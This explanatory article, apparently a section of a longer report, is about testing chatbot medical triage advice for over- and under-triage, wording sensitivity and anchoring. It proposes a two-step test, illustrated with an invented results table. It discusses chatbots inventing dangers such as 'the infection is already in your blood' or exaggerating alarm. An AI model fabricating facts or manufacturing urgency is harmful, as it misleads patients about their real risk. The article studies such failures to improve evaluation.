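The reference answer is also open to dispute. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* includes a similar patient, with flank pain and fever after painful urination. Its physicians accepted either seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or going to the emergency department immediately. The advice that Brown marked as over-triage would have been correct in that study.

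Finally, a reply may claim a danger that the facts don't support, for instance by telling this patient that the infection has already reached the blood. That would clearly be manufactured urgency. This seems the least likely of the four explanations, because Brown describes the chatbots as raising possible complications, which is different from inventing symptoms.

Under-triage has four matching explanations:

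| Source of the mismatch | Over-triage | Under-triage | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The chatbot accepts more unnecessary visits than the panel | The chatbot accepts more risk than the panel | See whether its advice leans the same way across many cases |
| Missing fact | It can't rule out a danger | It can't see a danger | Supply the fact and ask again |
| Disputed reference | Other clinicians would also send the patient sooner | Other clinicians would also let the patient wait | Ask clinicians outside the panel |
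| Judgement of danger | It claims a danger the facts don't support | It overlooks or dismisses a danger they do support | Compare each danger it mentions with the facts |

NHS 111's only mismatch in Brown's test was under-triage. It arranged a nurse's call for a patient with acute glaucoma, which can quickly destroy sight, instead of sending the patient straight to hospital. The nurse might have recognised the urgency, so the harm would depend on how soon the call came. The asthma case in the ChatGPT Health study fits two other explanations. The emergency label is disputable when the case is presented without measurements, but when measurements were included, the replies mentioned the raised carbon dioxide and then explained it away, so they lacked the urgency the case needed.

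A sore throat case in the same study shows that advice can seem alarmist because a fact is missing. A 24-year-old man had been ill for three days with a slight fever but could eat and drink. When he reported only his symptoms, 13 of ChatGPT Health's 16 replies were too urgent, often because he might need a strep test. When the message included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count, all 16 replies recommended home care.

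*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* suggests that some over-triage comes from answers close to a threshold. Asking a model the same question several times and taking its least urgent answer made it substantially more accurate on self-care cases, with little loss of accuracy on emergencies. Repetition would not have helped if the models had rated these cases as urgent every time. The researchers recommend this method only to developers who can test its safety, because a user who keeps asking until a chatbot says "stay at home" may be ignoring a correct warning.

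### A test in two steps

Evaluators can separate several of these explanations by varying the case and comparing the advice. They first change only clinically irrelevant wording, which should not affect the urgency of the advice. They then add or remove one warning sign, which should change it. This procedure combines methods from studies that reworded cases and studies that revealed or withheld facts, but none of those studies ran both steps in this form.

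In an invented case of kidney infection, a man writes that his 34-year-old wife has had burning when she urinates for three days and, since yesterday, pain in her right side and a temperature of 38.4°C. She is drinking, has not vomited, is not pregnant and is thinking clearly. Their GP can see her this afternoon. We take "see the GP today" as the reference answer, and we state that an appointment is available to remove one reason to dispute it.

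For the first step, one version adds that the husband is terrified, and another adds that her sister thinks it is nothing. For the second, one version changes "thinking clearly" to "suddenly confused", which makes the case an emergency because sudden confusion may mean sepsis. Another removes the fever and side pain from the original, leaving a probable bladder infection, which is less urgent. The husband writes every message, so adding the confusion doesn't also change who is describing her condition.

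These are invented results for four chatbots:

| Chatbot | Original | Terrified husband | Dismissive sister | Confusion added | Fever and pain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GP today | GP today | GP today | Emergency | GP this week |
| B | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | GP today |
| C | GP today | Emergency | GP this week | Emergency | GP this week |
| D | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency |

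Chatbot A's advice follows the clinical facts. B's advice is more urgent than A's wherever the scale allows, but it is unaffected by the irrelevant remarks and becomes less urgent when the warning signs go, as a cautious adviser's would. C gives three different answers to the same clinical facts, so at least two of them are unwarranted. D passes the first step perfectly because it sends everyone to hospital. Only the last column distinguishes D from B, since neither can recommend anything more urgent when the confusion appears.

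The test can't fully explain B, which may have a low threshold or may consistently and greatly overestimate the risk of sepsis. Asking it separately for its estimate of the risk, as Yamin and colleagues did, would help to tell which. Settling whether "GP today" was the right reference answer requires more clinicians, because changing the message can't do it.

Each version also needs several runs, because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary. In the ChatGPT Health study, the ketoacidosis patient with laboratory results was under-triaged in one of eight versions that described a white patient and four of eight that described a Black patient. Even if race had no effect, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 28% of the time.

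Choosing the warning sign also requires care. *BayesBench* (2026) offers a useful rule, which rates each fact by whether a triage clinician who heard only that fact would lean towards more urgent care, less urgent care or neither. For example, sudden onset is alarming and a long, stable course is reassuring. The rating gives the direction in which a fact should shift the advice, but clinicians still have to consider the whole case to judge whether the fact should change it.

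### When only the wording changes

The ChatGPT Health study used a version of the first step. Half of its messages included a remark from family or friends. Among edge cases, the urgency level differed from that in the reply to the plain message in 8 of 240 replies (3.3%) without a remark and 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one.

Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. The paper describes the remarks as playing the symptoms down, although one of its peer reviewers took them to include false alarm too. If they all played the symptoms down, it is strange that at least 11 of the 32 changes that followed a remark were towards more urgent care. The remarks may have made the advice less stable without consistently making it less urgent.

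Thirty of those 32 changes stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. An ordinary accuracy score would therefore count nearly all of them as correct, even though a relative's opinion had switched the advice between an appointment tomorrow and the emergency department tonight.

The study found no significant effect in clear cases, but it used a different measure there, counting only under-triage among patients who needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner. The under-triage rate was 17.9% without a remark and 13.4% with one, and nearly all of these errors came from the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios. Ramaswamy's team suggest that a remark has little effect when the clinical evidence is strong. That is plausible, but the clear-case result is too imprecise to show it.

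*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, compared five models with ten physicians on cases from patients' Reddit posts, messages to cancer clinics and medical exams. The researchers excluded cases where the patient's gender was likely to matter, then swapped or removed it in the rest. They also reworded the patients' own messages to sound more emphatic ("really", "very") or more hesitant ("I think", "maybe"). The physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: should the patient manage at home, see a clinician in person, or have a test or referral? Three physicians read each version, no physician saw two versions of the same case, and the majority answer on the original served as the reference.

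Gourabathina and colleagues use "overburden" for unnecessary escalation, and "harm" for care that someone wrongly recommends or withholds. Physicians had low rates of both. Most models had higher overburden rates, and rewording often widened the gap. But the models' errors were not always excess caution. Qwen's harm rate on the self-care question rose sharply with some rewordings, and DeepSeek often had high rates of both errors on the other two questions.

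Some rewordings may have changed the medicine as well as the tone. "Very painful" can mean worse pain than "painful". The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same:

| | Accuracy on original cases | Average change after rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
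| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

The models' results are good evidence that wording affects their advice, but the comparison with physicians is less fair than it looks. The second column includes only cases where at least two of the three physicians who read the new version gave the reference answer, so the physicians' accuracy could hardly fall. The filter removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewording. Ordinary disagreement between different physicians must account for some of these removals. For GPT-4o, the filter roughly halved the drop caused by emphatic wording, from about 10 points to about 5.

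On the filtered cases, DeepSeek's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell from about 83% to about 61% under all four rewordings. Changing a pronoun and adding "maybe" should not have almost identical effects, so the model may have been reacting to something that all the rewritten messages shared. A version that paraphrased each case without changing gender or tone would have helped to check this.

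Hesitant wording produced unwarranted escalation for one patient and unwarranted reassurance for another. The first described stomach pain, diarrhoea and constipation after a spicy lunch. All five models answered that no test was necessary, but all five recommended one after the message was reworded to sound more hesitant. The second, a cancer patient, reported a week of pain and difficulty swallowing. After a similar rewording, which included changing "difficulty swallowing" to "some difficulty swallowing", four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or a test. The physicians' majority answers did not change in either case.

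These five models are old, and newer ones may be more stable. The questions also didn't cover how soon the patient needed care, since a "visit" could mean a clinic appointment or the emergency department. The experiment is therefore direct evidence of unstable advice about whether to seek care, but only indirect evidence of unstable judgments about urgency.

### When a clinical fact changes

The paired versions in the ChatGPT Health study, with and without objective data, are a rough form of the second step. ChatGPT Health no longer over-triaged the sore throat when it was given reassuring test results. But alarming results hardly changed its advice to the asthma patient, and they made some of its replies to the ketoacidosis patient less urgent.

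However, the alarming results were given alongside normal ones. Several replies to the ketoacidosis patient mentioned normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. A cleaner test would be to add only the ketone reading and see whether the advice changes, then add the normal results and see whether it changes back.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, studied how advice changes as facts accumulate. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, conversations between a triage nurse and a patient, and asked for an Emergency Severity Index level at five points in each conversation. When the models had complete hospital records, their weighted kappa with the correct levels ranged from 0.59 to 0.70. Kappa was lower at every point in the conversations, and giving the models more of a conversation brought little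 or no improvement.

The researchers then deleted parts of the conversations. Removing the first four turns, which contained the patient's main complaint, usually made the levels less accurate. Removing later blocks made almost no difference overall, although kappa describes all the cases together, so changes in individual answers may have cancelled out.

This happened even though the models noticed the later facts. When asked to list warning signs from the later turns, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on an average of 3.8 signs per simulated patient at the most urgent level and 1.8 at the least urgent. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, the probability of the correct level typically fell by a factor of two to six as the conversation went on.

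Three emergency clinicians reached kappas of 0.89 to 0.94 on 50 of the simulated conversations, while the best model reached 0.30. Clinicians and models could both choose when to commit to a triage level, and the clinicians tended to wait for more evidence. Their agreement is unusually high for triage, so the simulated patients may have been easier to classify than real ones. That makes the models' results look worse, because the facts needed to classify the patients were evidently available.

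A chatbot with this weakness could send the woman with the kidney infection to hospital if the first message mentioned her confusion, but under-triage her if it came up in the fifth. The two-step test should therefore add the warning sign early in some conversations and late in others.

### Urgent words and urgent actions

Advice can sound urgent without recommending urgent care. In one reply to the asthma patient, ChatGPT Health described the condition as "unstable" and in need of "prompt treatment", but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A frightened reader might go to hospital because of the wording, while another might follow the timeframe and book an appointment.

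In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave Japanese symptom descriptions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each one, the model had to choose a main action from ten options, ranging from rest to calling an ambulance, and state separately when to act and what to do if things got worse.

For six urgent scenarios, the main action fell short of Harada's minimum in 99.7 to 100% of replies, depending on the settings. Replies typically recommended self-care for a sudden severe headache, for swollen lips with throat discomfort, and for bleeding that would not stop. Yet many replies to the urgent scenarios also said to act immediately. "Rest now" contains an urgent word but keeps the patient at home. A checker that searched for words such as "now" could score these replies as urgent even though the advice was dangerously mild.

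The near-total failure rate needs careful interpretation because the prompts told the model to behave as a layperson, not a clinician, and the options included asking family and searching online. The model may partly have been predicting what an ordinary person would do rather than giving advice. Harada also set the acceptable actions from Japanese triage literature without having clinicians review each case. Still, few clinicians would recommend self-care for swollen lips and throat discomfort, which can be the start of a blocked airway.

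By Harada's main measure, the model never over-triaged the milder cases. But that measure counted any action up to a clinic visit as acceptable, so sending every mild case to a clinic would also have produced a rate of zero. Under a stricter measure, which for the mildest cases allowed nothing beyond asking a pharmacist, the model over-triaged in at most 5% of replies under any setting.

Reducing the randomness of the model's answers made them much more consistent but no safer. In the urgent scenarios, the share of repeated runs that gave the most common action rose from about 45% to over 90%, but that action was still usually too mild. The first step of the two-step test has the same limit, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time.

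### What a triage label leaves out

A triage label records only the recommended action, so it can't be used to detect invented facts. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the kidney infection to see her GP today because "the infection is now in your blood". The advice to see a GP today matches the reference answer and would get full marks, but nothing she wrote supports the chatbot's reason. Medical knowledge would support only the weaker claim that the infection can spread to the blood. To catch this kind of error, a checker needs the patient's whole message and the whole reply, and has to trace each stated symptom, test result and danger to something the patient wrote or to sound medical knowledge.

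A reply that recommends the right level of care in an alarming tone is harder to judge, because some emergencies call for forceful language. A checker could show clinicians the facts and ask how likely serious harm is if the patient waits, then ask ordinary readers how likely the reply makes it seem. If clinicians put the risk at about 1% and most readers think it is 50% after reading the reply, the reply has exaggerated the danger even if its advice is right. The same comparison would catch a reply that tells someone to go to hospital so casually that they delay going.

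Stock warnings need to be compared across many replies. "Seek emergency care if you become confused" is sensible safety-netting for a kidney infection. But if a chatbot attaches the same sentence to 95% of replies about infections and 95% about sprained ankles, the user can't learn anything from it about their own risk. A checker who reads one reply at a time will probably approve each warning. Counting how often the warning appears with and without a relevant symptom would show whether it depends on the facts of the case.

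A triage label can also miss a failure to press for help. In the ChatGPT Health scenario where normal laboratory results made the crisis-line banner disappear, the replies advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours with or without those results. Both sets of replies therefore received the same triage labels, although the set without the banner lacked a direct route to immediate help.

Some researchers already score whether a reply recognised every warning sign separately from the action it advised. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the signs in 44 of 50 high-risk replies about breathing problems but gave an exact or acceptable level of urgency in only 42. The counts were 39 and 36 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 34 and 31 for Grok 4.1. So at least two replies from ChatGPT-5.5, and at least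 three from each of the other models, recognised every sign but did not give an acceptable level of urgency. Those replies need a different correction from replies that missed the signs.

A fuller check would take more of clinicians' time than comparing two labels, and judging the overall urgency of a free-text reply is hard even for careful readers. Narrower questions should be easier. For example, anyone can check whether the patient's message mentioned confusion and whether the chatbot's reply claimed that it did.
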